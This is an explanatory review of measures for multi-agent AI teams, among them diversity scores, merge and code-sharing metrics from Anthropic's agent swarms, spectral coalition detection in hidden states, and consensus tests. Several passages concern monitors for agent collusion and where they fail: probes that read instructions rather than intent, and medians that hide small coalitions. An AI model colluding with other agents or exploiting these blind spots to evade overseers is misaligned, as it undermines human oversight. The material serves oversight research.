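Another way to look inside a team is to measure how differently its members behave. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, do this by giving two agents the same observations and comparing the actions each would be likely to take. They then average this difference, d, over all pairs of the n agents:

SND = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ d(i, j)

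System neural diversity (SND) can reveal differences that reward does not. In one experiment, four simulated robots had to reach goals, and the researchers varied how many of them shared a goal. Reward reached the same level in every case, but SND fell as more robots shared a goal and came to behave alike. In another experiment, two connected robots had to carry an uneven load through a gap. Teams whose robots followed identical behaviour rules did as well as teams whose robots followed different ones, until the researchers added noise to the robots' observations. The teams with different rules then coped better.

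But SND is an average over pairs, so it has the same weakness as average cross-play. Suppose six agents form two clusters of three, where agents in the same cluster behave identically and agents in different clusters are a distance x apart. Nine of the 15 pairs contain one agent from each cluster, so SND is 9x/15 = 0.6x. Six agents that are all 0.6x apart have the same SND but no clusters.

An older measure can distinguish these two teams. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, starts by counting agents as alike only if they behave almost identically, and then gradually loosens the standard. At each level, the method groups similar agents together and calculates the entropy of the groups:

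H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of agents in group k. Entropy, H, is 0 if all the agents are in one group and 1 bit if they are in two equal groups. Hierarchic social entropy adds up H over all levels of difference. The team with two clusters has an entropy of 1 bit until the difference allowed within a group reaches x and the clusters merge, so its score is x. The six agents that differ by 0.6x start as six separate groups, with entropy log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and merge at 0.6x, so their score is 2.58 × 0.6x = 1.55x.

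However, six agents that all differ by 0.39x would also score x, so this measure cannot distinguish the clustered team from an unclustered one. Balch acknowledges that a single number does not show how many classes of agent there are or how many agents are in each. The method's tree diagram shows both, because it records which agents merge at each level.

Recent versions of SND give more detail or take less computation. *Structured Diversity Control* (2025) calculates separate scores within and between groups. In the example, the score is 0 within groups and x between them, which describes the team exactly, but someone has to supply the groups first. *Graph-SND* (2026) averages over selected pairs, such as agents that communicate, instead of comparing every pair in a large team. If each selected pair lies within a single cluster, the score is 0 however different the clusters are.

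### Eighty agents building one game

A software project's version history usually shows who wrote each line, but summary scores can discard that information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described an experiment in which swarms of 10 to 80 AI agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all the agents shared a discussion forum and a code repository.

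To change the game, an agent opened a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code. *Merging* it adds the change to the main version. Anthropic's first measure, the *merge fraction*, was the share of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end.

The second measure, *code sharing*, was based on how much of each agent's files other agents had written. If w_f is the share of file f that an agent wrote, its score is:

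code sharing = Σ w_f (1 − w_f) / Σ w_f

The sums cover all the files the agent worked on. An agent that wrote every line of its files scores 0, and one that made only small contributions to other agents' files scores close to 1. If an agent wrote all of one file and a fifth of another, its score is (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8)/1.2 = 0.13. Anthropic reported the score of the median agent in each swarm.

| Model | Merge fraction | How the agents worked |
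|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Low, especially in large swarms | They edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | High | They hardly touched one another's files |
| Sonnet 5 | High | They shared files more than the other agents with high merge fractions |

In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both completed few of them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but their agents mainly avoided conflict by working apart. The merge fraction alone does not distinguish this from working together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merge fraction with relatively high code sharing.

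Working apart is not necessarily a fault, since human programmers also divide projects into parts. But a game's parts have to fit together, and neither measure tests whether they do. Anthropic judged all the games bad. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were hard to understand.

Both measures were also averages over three sets of instructions. One told agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and the third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Anthropic found that the instructions made little difference, but no one could tell this from the averages alone, which combine swarms with and without an appointed leader.

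The merge fraction can hide a team whose work is never merged. Suppose ten teams each open 100 pull requests, and the swarm merges 900 in total. The merge fraction is 90% whether every team has 10 unmerged pull requests or one team has all 100.

The median sharing score can hide a small group of agents who connect everyone's work. Suppose 76 of 80 agents write their own files without help, while the other four jointly write the files that connect the parts, each contributing a quarter of every file. The four score 0.75 and the rest score 0, so the median is 0. It would also be 0 if nobody connected the parts. As many as 39 of the 80 agents could share code without changing the median. Anthropic's figures therefore describe the typical agent well, but a small group could still have done most of the connecting.

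Agents can also act alike without coordinating. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents based on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic attributes such matches to the agents' shared model and similar context, so the matches are weak evidence of a coalition.

Anthropic's comparison of two ways to search for software vulnerabilities shows how a total can also mislead about which method works better. A swarm of 45 agents based on Mythos Preview, which could discuss their work on a forum, found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while agents working independently found 21. But the swarm processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its discoveries were outside the core code assigned to the independent agents. Within the core code, the two methods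 found similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same amount of text processed. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods, so a security team that chose the swarm for its higher total and dropped the independent agents would have missed nine of the 21 that those agents found.

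## Hidden states of learning agents: equal total dependence, different coalitions

Agents can act alike without affecting one another, as when 18 of Anthropic's agents chose the same branch name. They can also depend on one another in ways that their rewards do not show. In May 2026, Berg and colleagues published a method that searches agents' hidden states for such dependence and lists the members of a group. They tested it on small learning programs and a language model.

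### From hidden states to a table of pairs

Each number in a hidden state is the output of one artificial neuron in a layer of the network. Two agents that take the same action can have very different hidden states, and agents with closely related hidden states can take different actions.

To compare two agents, Berg and colleagues recorded their hidden states over many episodes (separate plays of a game) and picked a few neurons at random from each agent. They sorted each neuron's outputs into eight bins by value and estimated the mutual information between a neuron in one agent and a neuron in the other. They averaged these estimates over the sampled neurons and entered the result in one cell of a table, M, with a row and a column for every agent.

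Estimates of this kind are too high when there are few samples, because some outputs vary together by chance. With 200 samples and eight bins, two unrelated neurons appear to share about 0.18 bits unless the analyst corrects for this error. The error makes subgroups look weaker than they are. If the true values are 0.30 bits inside subgroups and 0.10 between them, the within/across ratio, R, is 3, but adding 0.18 to both values lowers it to 1.7.

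### How the method divides the agents

Choosing the division that cuts the least dependence tends to separate a single agent from the rest, because isolating one of 12 agents breaks only 11 pairs, while dividing them in half breaks 36. A method for finding two coalitions therefore has to take the size of each side into account. It also has to be fast. A computer can easily check all 2,047 ways of dividing 12 agents in two, but for 50 agents there are about 563 trillion.

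Berg and colleagues use a shortcut. It gives each agent i a number, x_i, and looks for the numbers that make this ratio as small as possible:

λ = Σ M_ij (x_i − x_j)² / Σ d_i x_i²

The sum in the numerator covers every pair of agents, and d_i is agent i's total dependence on all the others. Closely tied agents tend to get similar numbers, because a large difference between them would make the ratio large. The numbers, each multiplied by its agent's d_i, must add up to zero, so some are positive and others negative. The split puts agents with positive numbers on one side and agents with negative numbers on the other.

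To find the numbers, a program builds a matrix, the *normalised Laplacian*:

L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2)

Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix with the totals d_i on its diagonal. An *eigenvector* of L is a list of numbers that L multiplies by a constant, called its *eigenvalue*. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0. The second smallest is the lowest possible λ, and its eigenvector, the *Fiedler vector*, has the same signs as the x_i.

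In a group of four agents, A and B share 0.5 bits, as do C and D, and each of the other four pairs shares 0.1 bits. The total is 1.4 bits, and each agent's own total, d_i, is 0.7. The best numbers are 1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Only the four weak pairs then have different numbers, which differ by 2, so the numerator is 4 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.6. The denominator is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, which gives λ = 0.57. Grouping A with C and B with D instead would split both strong pairs and raise λ to 1.71.

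| Arrangement | Total (bits) | Best split | R | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tied to B, C tied to D | 1.4 | AB / CD | 5 | 0.57 |
| A tied to C, B tied to D | 1.4 | AC / BD | 5 | 0.57 |
| All pairs equal (0.233 each) | 1.4 | None | 1 | 1.33 |

Unlike the total, the eigenvalue distinguishes a group with two pairs from one without. An observer also needs the signs of the Fiedler vector's entries to tell which agents are in each pair.

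When all the pairs are equal, every possible split has the same λ, so tiny errors in the estimates decide which one the program returns. Bailey and Schneider (2026) encountered this problem in an earlier study of the same method, *When Wholes Resist Decomposition*, where they measured the share of total dependence that crosses the split. In the example, this share is 0.29 for the arrangements with two pairs. For equal pairs, it is 0.67 if the split is two against two and 0.50 if it is one against three, so the share can jump between these values even when the agents haven't changed. It fluctuated for this reason in their simulation of perfectly synchronised oscillators. For unconnected oscillators, the share stayed at a moderate level because short records produced chance dependence.

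The shortcut usually finds a good split when one exists. *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) compared a similar method, based on correlations, with an exhaustive search in 100 small simulated networks. That method did as well as the search in 95 of them.

A more complete total would not remove the need for a split. *Total correlation* measures all the dependence in a group at once:

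TC = Σ H(X_i) − H(X_1, …, X_n)

Total correlation is the sum of the uncertainty (entropy, H) in each agent's choice minus the uncertainty in all the choices together. Suppose four agents each choose left or right with equal probability, so their individual entropies sum to 4 bits. If A always matches B and C always matches D, two choices determine all four, and total correlation is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. It is also 2 bits if the pairs are A–C and B–D, or if A, B and C always match and D chooses independently. The sum of pairwise mutual information is 2 bits for either set of pairs but 3 bits for the trio, so in this example it distinguishes the trio from the pairs. However, total correlation includes dependence that appears only among three or more agents, which pairwise values can miss. Riedl tests for this kind of dependence in LLM teams.

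### Twelve agents in three groups

The first experiment had 12 agents in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. The agents trained by reinforcement learning for 20,000 episodes. An agent earned more when more of its group chose the group's most common action, plus a bonus of 0.5 when it matched its partner. By episode 5,000, all four members of a group chose the same action in more than 95 percent of episodes.

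Berg and colleagues ran this experiment five times from different random starting points. A single two-way split cannot separate three groups, so they counted a split as clean if it kept each group whole. Only three of the 2,047 possible splits are clean, and the method found one of them in four of the five runs. In the fifth, it put one agent on the wrong side.

They then applied the method again to find the pairs, and report that it kept all six pairs together in every run. It is hard to see how this could be true of the fifth run, because the first split had already separated an agent from its partner. Perhaps they made the later splits within the known groups. The other four runs still show that M contained both levels of grouping.

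In the second experiment, two agents from different groups swapped places after 10,000 of 25,000 episodes. Average reward dipped while the agents learned to match their new partners. It then returned to its earlier level, as expected, because the reward depends on how well agents match their groups and not on who is in them. But in M, each agent that had moved came to share more information with its new group than with its old one, and the split matched the new groups and pairs in all five runs.

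Berg and colleagues conclude that the method can track a reorganisation even when observable behaviour shows no sign of it. But in this experiment they compared it only with average reward. A table of how often each pair of agents chose the same action would probably have shown the swap too. Before the swap, one of the agents that moved matched group A more than 95 percent of the time, and afterwards it had to match group B. If there were four equally common actions and the groups chose independently, its agreement with group A would have fallen to about 25 percent. The experiment shows that average reward can hide a change of membership, but it doesn't show that detecting the change requires hidden states.

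### When shared information looks like a coalition

A third experiment tested whether the method would mistake similar behaviour for a coalition. Each of three groups had a fixed rule that turned eight input numbers into one of four actions. Each of the 12 agents learned its group's rule separately, without exchanging messages with the others or affecting their rewards. On the same inputs, members of a group chose the same action 98.4 percent of the time. Two standard clustering methods applied to these actions found all three groups without error.

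To measure hidden states, the researchers gave every agent its own random inputs. M was then almost uniform (R = 1.01), and the split did not isolate any group. When they gave all agents the same inputs instead, the three groups appeared clearly in M, although the agents were still unconnected.

The comparison is a useful warning about shared inputs, but R = 1.01 is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. R had to be close to 1 because programs that receive independent inputs and exchange nothing during the measurement have independent hidden states, whatever they learned beforehand and even if they trained together.

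The warning about shared inputs also applies to the first two experiments. Partners shared two targets, one for the group and one for the pair. Other members of the same group shared only the group target, and agents in different groups shared none. These shared targets alone could have produced both the groups and the pairs in M. The groups can still reasonably be called coalitions, because each agent's reward depended on what the others did, so the agents adapted to one another during training. But the measurements do not separate the effects of that training from those of the shared targets. Giving each trained agent its own random targets, as in the third experiment, would show how much of the pattern remained.

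Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they record two people's brains at once to see whether they are interacting. Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, paired recordings from people who had taken part in the same experiment separately, so they could not have interacted. Common measures still showed connections between their brains. A stricter statistical test would not have removed these connections, because the recordings really were similar.

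Burgess uses pendulum clocks to explain the possible causes. Two clocks can swing in step because each nudges the other through a shared support, because one drives the other, or because something else drives both. Unconnected clocks can also stay in step if they swing at the same rate. For language-model agents, a shared prompt is like an outside influence that drives both clocks, and a shared model is like two clocks of the same design. *Environmental effects on inter-brain coupling* points out that people who use similar mental strategies, such as counting, can have similar brain activity even without receiving the same stimulus.

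Burgess looks at irregularities to distinguish interaction from coincidence. Two good, unconnected clocks will keep similar time, but their small errors will be unrelated. If one clock briefly runs ahead and the other does too, they are probably connected or respond to a common influence. An analyst could apply the same idea to agents by removing the behaviour that their shared model and instructions predict and checking whether the remaining variations match. A match would not prove that one agent had influenced the other, because unrecorded influences could still affect both.

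### Four names in a language model

Berg and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They gave it short texts about four people, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and recorded the hidden state at each name in the 14th of the model's 28 layers. The "agents" in this test were therefore four words in a text processed by one model. Berg and colleagues treat the test as evidence that the mathematics works on language models, not that a single model contains coalitions of interacting agents.

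Some texts described two teams of two, and others a single team of four. The researchers used 200 differently worded versions of each kind and repeated the test five times with new versions. The split matched the two teams in all five repeats. With the single-team texts, it matched that same division only once, which is about what chance would give.

The difference in strength was small, with an R of 1.086 for two teams and 1.004 for one. In a group of four, an R of 1.086 corresponds to a second eigenvalue of about 1.30, compared with 1.33 when all pairs are equal. The best evidence that the model represented the two teams is therefore that the split was the same every time. Another part of the paper gives R for the two-team texts as 1.16, which is also the value for a different set of texts and may explain the discrepancy.

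In this comparison, the total also differed between the two kinds of text, at 2.58 for two teams and 1.13 for one. Berg and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer wording of the two-team texts, and note that a total cannot show whether the extra dependence is inside the teams. But R is close to 1 both when all the agents are strongly tied and when none of them are. If the totals are in bits, estimation error alone could produce about 1.1 for six unrelated pairs, so the method may have measured the "single team" as four unconnected names. An observer needs both the total and R to tell a united group from separate agents.

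The clearest evidence that a total can hide coalitions comes from three other sets of texts. In the first, the team labels matched the descriptions of who worked together. In the second, the labels put Alice with Bob and Carol with Dave, but the text described Alice working closely with Carol. The third described the same interactions as the second but had no labels.

| Texts | Total dependence | R for the label split | R for the interaction split | Split found in all five repeats |
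|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and interactions agree | 3.59 | 1.16 | 0.98 | Labels |
| Labels and interactions conflict | 3.49 | 1.15 | 0.98 | Labels |
| Interactions only | 3.81 | 0.93 | 1.19 | Interactions |

The totals differed by at most 9 percent, but removing the labels changed which people the method grouped together. An observer with only the total might have noticed a small rise from 3.49 to 3.81, but could not have known that Alice's partner had changed from Bob to Carol.

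The third row also shows a problem with dividing every group in two. The texts described Alice and Carol working together, while Bob and Dave each worked alone. The method still put Bob and Dave on the same side, because it must assign every agent to one of the two sides. An overseer who took both sides to be coalitions would then investigate a partnership between Bob and Dave that didn't exist. Reporting the dependence within each side separately would help, since R averages the two.

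The names' positions in the text may also have contributed to the results, because teammates' names tended to appear close together, as they would in any natural description of a team. Berg and colleagues varied which name filled each role and which team came first, but neither change separates teammates' names. The split also recovered teams from descriptions of interactions that contained no team labels (R = 1.075), so it was not just detecting the word "team". When new texts put the four people into different pairs, the split matched the new pairs in all five repeats.

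The conflicting texts suggest that a monitor may find the teams named in the agents' instructions even when the agents are working in other combinations. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports a related weakness in monitors that look for collusion in hidden states. These monitors mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude, not that it had decided to. Berg and colleagues recommend removing or controlling for explicit labels. That is easy in an experiment, but deployed agents usually need to know which team they are on.

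### Agents that act alike can fail together

Clustering by behaviour finds three groups in Berg and colleagues' third experiment, and they call this a false alarm. That is fair if the overseer is trying to prevent collusion, because the agents had no way to communicate. But the groups matter if the overseer is trying to prevent shared mistakes. Members of a group responded identically to 98.4 percent of inputs, so an input that caused one of them to make a mistake would usually have caused the others to make it too.

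Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much this reduces the value of having several agents. They tested four small language models on questions with one right and one wrong answer, running copies of each model separately. Between copies of the same model, errors had an average correlation, ρ, of 0.68. The researchers converted this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

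N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand copies are worth only 1.5. In simulated markets where copies of one model bet on the answers, increasing their number from five to 40 did not improve accuracy. The correlation between different models was lower, at 0.40, so ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Using several models therefore somewhat reduces shared mistakes. Closing the message channels between agents might break up a coalition, but it would not reduce mistakes that the agents make separately.

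Agents' errors can be highly correlated even if the agents are not unusually alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the null model, and gives question difficulty as an example. Suppose half the questions are easy and every model gets 90 percent of them right, while half are hard and every model gets only 10 percent right. Within each half, the models make their mistakes independently. Each model is right half the time overall, so a null model that ignores difficulty predicts that two models will both be right or both be wrong on 50 percent of questions. They do so on 82 percent, and their errors correlate at 0.64. A null model that accounts for difficulty predicts this level of agreement. Even so, a majority vote among these models would be wrong on almost every hard question, and adding more models would make it wrong on those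 questions even more often.

The choice of null model matters even more for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82 over 568 forecasting questions. It calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast, so all three models' errors include the same outcome. This raises the correlation even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two people forecast the same coin flips, and their estimates varied independently around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors would correlate at 0.96.

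### Testing influence by changing one agent

Mutual information is calculated from observations of agents, so it cannot show whether changing one agent's behaviour would change another's. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using their method to choose agents for closer investigation, not to detect collusion or intent. Bailey and Schneider call for experiments that disturb a system and measure its response. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) combines the two approaches in a monitor for language-model agents that looks for unusual hidden states and tests how much one agent's communication changes another's actions.

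*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) presents a test that does not require access to hidden states. Yang asked a language model for an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, showed it a neighbour's opinion, and recorded how its answer changed as the neighbour's number varied. The slope, called the *coupling gain*, was 0.43 for a DeepSeek model, so raising the neighbour's number by 10 points raised the model's answer by 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest value of the five models tested, 0.15. The values were much the same when Yang presented the number without attributing it to a neighbour, so the test measures how strongly a model responds to information, which is not necessarily social influence.

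Yang also tested whether agents agreed because they influenced one another or because each would have given the same answer anyway. In one test, the agents started with different estimates of how much of the Earth's surface is water. Groups based on a Qwen model ended at about the correct figure, 71 percent, whether their initial average was 15 or 90 percent, so their agreement reflected information already in the model. Groups based on DeepSeek ended close to their initial average, as groups do when their members average one another's opinions. Measuring only final agreement would not have distinguished these two processes.

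But an agent's response to one neighbour did not predict its behaviour in a group. DeepSeek responded most strongly to a single neighbour, yet six DeepSeek agents remained far apart in a written discussion. Claude agents responded least to a single neighbour but came close to agreement in discussion. Yang got better predictions by measuring how far a model moved towards the written opinions of a whole group. Across 16 models, those that moved further in this test ended their discussions with less disagreement (a correlation of −0.70). Even a table built from direct tests of influence between pairs could therefore be misleading about how the agents will behave together.

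## Panels of language models: local agreement without a common answer

Hirota and colleagues found close agreement between neighbours but no common answer in panels of 50 language-model agents. The agents repeatedly revised an estimate of a clock time. In most of the earlier cases, a score for the whole group hid structure inside it. Here, a measure of local structure was misleading, and a measure of global order would have revealed the lack of a common answer.

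### How the clock panels worked

Hirota and colleagues asked each agent to act as an event analyst and estimate what time of day an event would peak. They arranged the agents in a ring, and each agent saw the latest estimates of its R nearest neighbours on each side. In the main experiments R was 5 or 7, so each agent saw the estimates of 10 or 14 others.

Each agent began with a private hint, ranging from 00:00 for the first agent to 23:59 for the last in steps of about 29 minutes. In each later round, all the agents revised their estimates at once, with instructions to give their own previous estimate the same weight as their neighbours' estimates combined. They saw one another's times but not the reasons for them. Most trials lasted 30 rounds.

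Clock times need a special kind of average because they wrap around at midnight. The ordinary average of 23:50 and 00:10 is noon, although the two times are only 20 minutes apart. The researchers therefore turned each time into an angle:

θ = 2π × (minutes after midnight) / 1440

For example, 06:00 becomes 90 degrees and 12:00 becomes 180 degrees. Global order, r, and local order then work just as they do for headings. The team averaged each agent's local order, Z_i, from round 20 onwards and measured how much it varied around the ring:

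ΔZ = (highest average Z_i) − (lowest average Z_i)

When ΔZ is close to 0, all the agents agree with their neighbours to about the same extent, but they may still give very different answers.

### Synchronised, twisted and chimera-like panels

In a *synchronised* panel, all the agents give about the same time. In a *twisted* panel, neighbours give similar times, but the estimates pass through the whole clock as one goes around the ring. In a *chimera-like* panel, some agents agree closely with their neighbours, while others have neighbours whose estimates are scattered.

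| Pattern | Global order | Local order | ΔZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised | Above 0.9 | High | Near 0 |
| Twisted | Below 0.1 | Above 0.7 on average | 0 if the twist is even |
| Chimera-like | 0.9 or lower | Above 0.9 for some agents, below 0.7 for others | Above 0.2 |

The names come from the physics of coupled oscillators, repeating systems such as pendulums that influence one another's timing. Abrams and Strogatz, in *Chimera States for Coupled Oscillators*, analysed a pattern that Kuramoto and colleagues had first noticed in simulations. A ring of identical oscillators split into one region that moved in step and another that drifted. The pattern is named after the chimera, a Greek monster made of parts of different animals.

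Twisted patterns can be very persistent. Groisman, De Vita and colleagues (2025), in *The size of the sync basin resolved*, studied rings in which each oscillator responds only to its two nearest neighbours. A twist is stable if it makes fewer full turns than a quarter of the number of oscillators, so a ring of 50 could hold up to 12 turns. From a random start, the number of turns usually settles before distant oscillators can affect one another. Hirota and colleagues use these terms to describe the agents' answers and do not claim that language models obey the oscillator equations.

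### More reasoning did not produce a common answer

The main experiment used gpt-5-mini, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. Hirota and colleagues ran 16 trials at minimal effort, ten at low effort and ten at medium effort. All 20 panels at low and medium effort were twisted, although ΔZ was about 0.42 lower than at minimal effort, which could look like a move towards consensus. Their global order averaged 0.010 at low effort and 0.008 at medium effort, and their estimates made exactly one turn around the clock in every round from round 20 onwards.

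The researchers then changed which agents saw each other by repeatedly replacing two links, such as A–B and C–D, with A–D and C–B. Every agent kept the same number of peers, but those peers now came from all around the ring. All 25 of the main rewired panels synchronised, including panels of Qwen and Gemini models.

The researchers tried 2,187 combinations of starting rounds and thresholds for separating the patterns, and none changed the label of any of the 20 twisted panels or the 25 synchronised ones. The chimera-like label was more sensitive to the settings, applying to 55 of the 228 clock trials at the main settings and to between 41 and 68 at others.

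Of all the clock trials, 90 had a ΔZ below 0.03. Treating such a low value as a sign of consensus would have been wrong in 36 of them, or 40 percent, because those panels were twisted. Global order would have exposed all 36 errors, so despite its weaknesses, replacing it with a local measure would be a mistake.

Global order is not enough by itself either. It would typically be about 0.13 for fifty random times and is 0 for an even twist, so both look like disorder. Local order distinguishes them, since with R = 7 it would be about 0.23 for random times and is 0.86 for an even twist.

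Hirota and colleagues also checked whether high global order was hiding a small faction, as it does in the 95-to-5 group. They looked for periods of five rounds in a row in which at least two agents stayed more than six hours from the panel's average time. Nine of the 67 panels with high average global order had such a period, but global order did not stay above 0.9 throughout any of these periods, so high global order did not hide a lasting minority in these trials.

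### Why averaging preserves a twist

Suppose 50 estimates are spaced evenly around a 24-hour clock, 28.8 minutes apart, and one agent's estimate is 12:00. With R = 7, the agent sees seven earlier times and seven later ones. Each earlier time is matched by a later one equally far from 12:00, such as 11:31 and 12:29, so the average is 12:00 and the agent's estimate stays the same. This is true for every agent, so they can all follow the averaging instruction perfectly without the panel getting closer to a common answer.

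The same argument works for a twist with k full turns among N agents. Adding up the neighbours' arrows gives:

Σ e^(iθ_j) = e^(iθ_i) × 2 Σ cos(2πkm/N)

The sum on the left covers agent i's neighbours, and the sum on the right runs from m = 1 to R. The sideways parts of the arrows cancel in pairs, so the neighbours' average points exactly at agent i's own estimate as long as the sum of cosines is positive. Rewiring breaks up the matched pairs, so an agent's neighbours usually pull it towards a different time.

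Agents at higher effort followed the instruction more closely, which may explain why their panels kept the twist. An agent that follows the instruction should move about halfway towards its neighbours' average. The measured fraction was 0.47 at low effort and 0.49 at medium effort, but only 0.22 at minimal effort, where the agents' movements were also much more erratic.

Averaging only partly explains the patterns. Hirota and colleagues built a simulation in which agents averaged their neighbours' estimates with some random error and occasionally copied a neighbour. It predicted the right pattern in 11 of 22 experimental conditions, compared with 10 for guessing "twisted" every time.

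### How far the clock results extend

The initial hints already formed a near-perfect twist, with a global order of about 0.02 and an average local order of 0.92 for R = 5 and 0.86 for R = 7. The higher-effort agents may therefore have preserved a pattern the researchers gave them. To test this, the researchers shuffled the hints among the agents. Two medium-effort panels still ended up twisted, in opposite directions, and their local order rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.86. Of five minimal-effort panels, two synchronised, two became chimera-like and one fitted none of the patterns. This shows that a twist can form from a disordered start, but two trials are too few to show how often it happens.

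The task also had no true answer, so agreement on a time did not show that the agents were accurate. In a separate experiment, agents scored short passages of writing from 1 to 100. Rewiring again made local agreement more uniform, but the researchers could not tell whether the scores improved because they had no independent measure of the passages' quality.

Rewiring may matter less when the agents already hold opinions. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small language models changed their confidence in a statement after seeing a peer's opinion. Some responses moved away from the peer's opinion, which cannot happen when agents average their opinions. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in outcomes. For four of the eight models, the simulated populations became confident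 in false claims regardless of the network. The clock agents had little reason to prefer any time, so the pattern of links probably had more influence on their result.

Network structure can still matter for newer models. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents that could not communicate failed to reach consensus in a network of tight clusters joined by a few links. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) tested whether groups of 16 agents could settle on shared names. Agents in tightly connected neighbourhoods coordinated more successfully than others, and agents that bridged different parts of the network did worse, a difference that an average success rate would hide.

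### When agents need to give different answers

Some tasks require agents to contribute different things, so agreement is the wrong measure of how well they coordinate. In Riedl's guessing game, ten agents pick numbers from 0 to 50 that must add up to a hidden target. If the target is 85, the total is too low when every agent guesses 8 and too high when every agent guesses 9. The group succeeds if five agents guess 8 and five guess 9, but agents that always act alike will go back and forth between totals of 80 and 90. The agents can't arrange the split openly because they don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group.

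Riedl analysed the groups with *information decomposition*, which divides the information that several sources give about a target into three kinds. *Redundant* information is available from each source alone, *unique* information comes from only one source, and *synergistic* information is available only from the sources together. Suppose A, B and a target, Y, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives the information about Y in bits.

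| How Y is set | From A alone | From B alone | From both | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B always match, and Y matches them | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Y matches A, and B is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
| A and B are unrelated, and Y is 1 if they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

In general, the four parts add up to the total:

I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

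A table of pairs can miss synergistic dependence. If Y in the last row were a third agent, the mutual information would be 0 for all three pairs, so a spectral method would find nothing, even though any two of the agents completely determine the third.

### Three prompts for the same game

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and advised agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who volunteers as a coding mentor. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls this the *theory of mind* condition, after the ability to reason about what others are thinking.

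The agents behaved differently under different prompts, but the success rate alone would not reveal this because it did not differ significantly between the prompts. In the persona groups, agents were more likely to develop lasting differences, such as consistently guessing higher or lower than others. These differences were most common in the theory of mind groups.

Riedl also used a "coalition test" on sets of three agents. It asks how much their current guesses reveal about V, the group's error in the next round:

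I₃ = I(three agents' guesses; V)

G₃ = I₃ − (the most that any two of the three reveal)

I₃ was clearly above its shuffled baseline only in the theory of mind groups, which suggests that their agents' guesses were more closely tied to the group's progress. G₃ was about zero in these groups, so a third agent added little information beyond the best pair. Riedl concludes that the agents were aligning with the group's total, the only thing they got feedback on, rather than forming special ties among three agents.

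However, this test could easily miss a coalition. A group of ten contains 120 possible trios, and Riedl reported the median G₃ across all of them. Suppose eight agents formed a coalition, and only trios made up entirely of its members had a positive G₃. That would be 56 trios, fewer than half, so the median would still be zero.

To find out what made groups successful, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds. Comparing whole games would have been misleading because failing groups play longer and have more time to develop complicated patterns. Neither measure predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that performance improves only when agents both contribute different things and are aligned on the group's goal.

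The evidence linking synergy and redundancy to success is weaker than the comparison of prompts, because Riedl assigned the prompts at random but could not assign synergy or redundancy. The estimated effect of the theory of mind prompt on success through synergy was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.053). The experiments also covered only one game, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour.

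### Using synergy to define emergence

Researchers often describe a group of agents as "emergent" or "more than the sum of its parts" when it does something its members could not do alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that such claims are too vague to compare or dispute. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome relevant to its task. Anyone claiming emergence would then have to specify the parts, the outcome and the time lag, so that someone else could test the claim.

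The main objection to information decomposition is that it is hard to calculate and needs a lot of data, while simpler measures are available. Riedl and Rosas agree that researchers should keep using simpler measures, but argue that interpreting them requires distinguishing redundancy from synergy. Ordinary mutual information could be equally high for a team of identical copies and a team of specialists.

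### Why synergy is hard to measure

Researchers have not agreed on how to separate the four kinds of information. For two sources, mutual information gives only three equations for four unknowns, so an analyst has to add a rule. One common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide alone.

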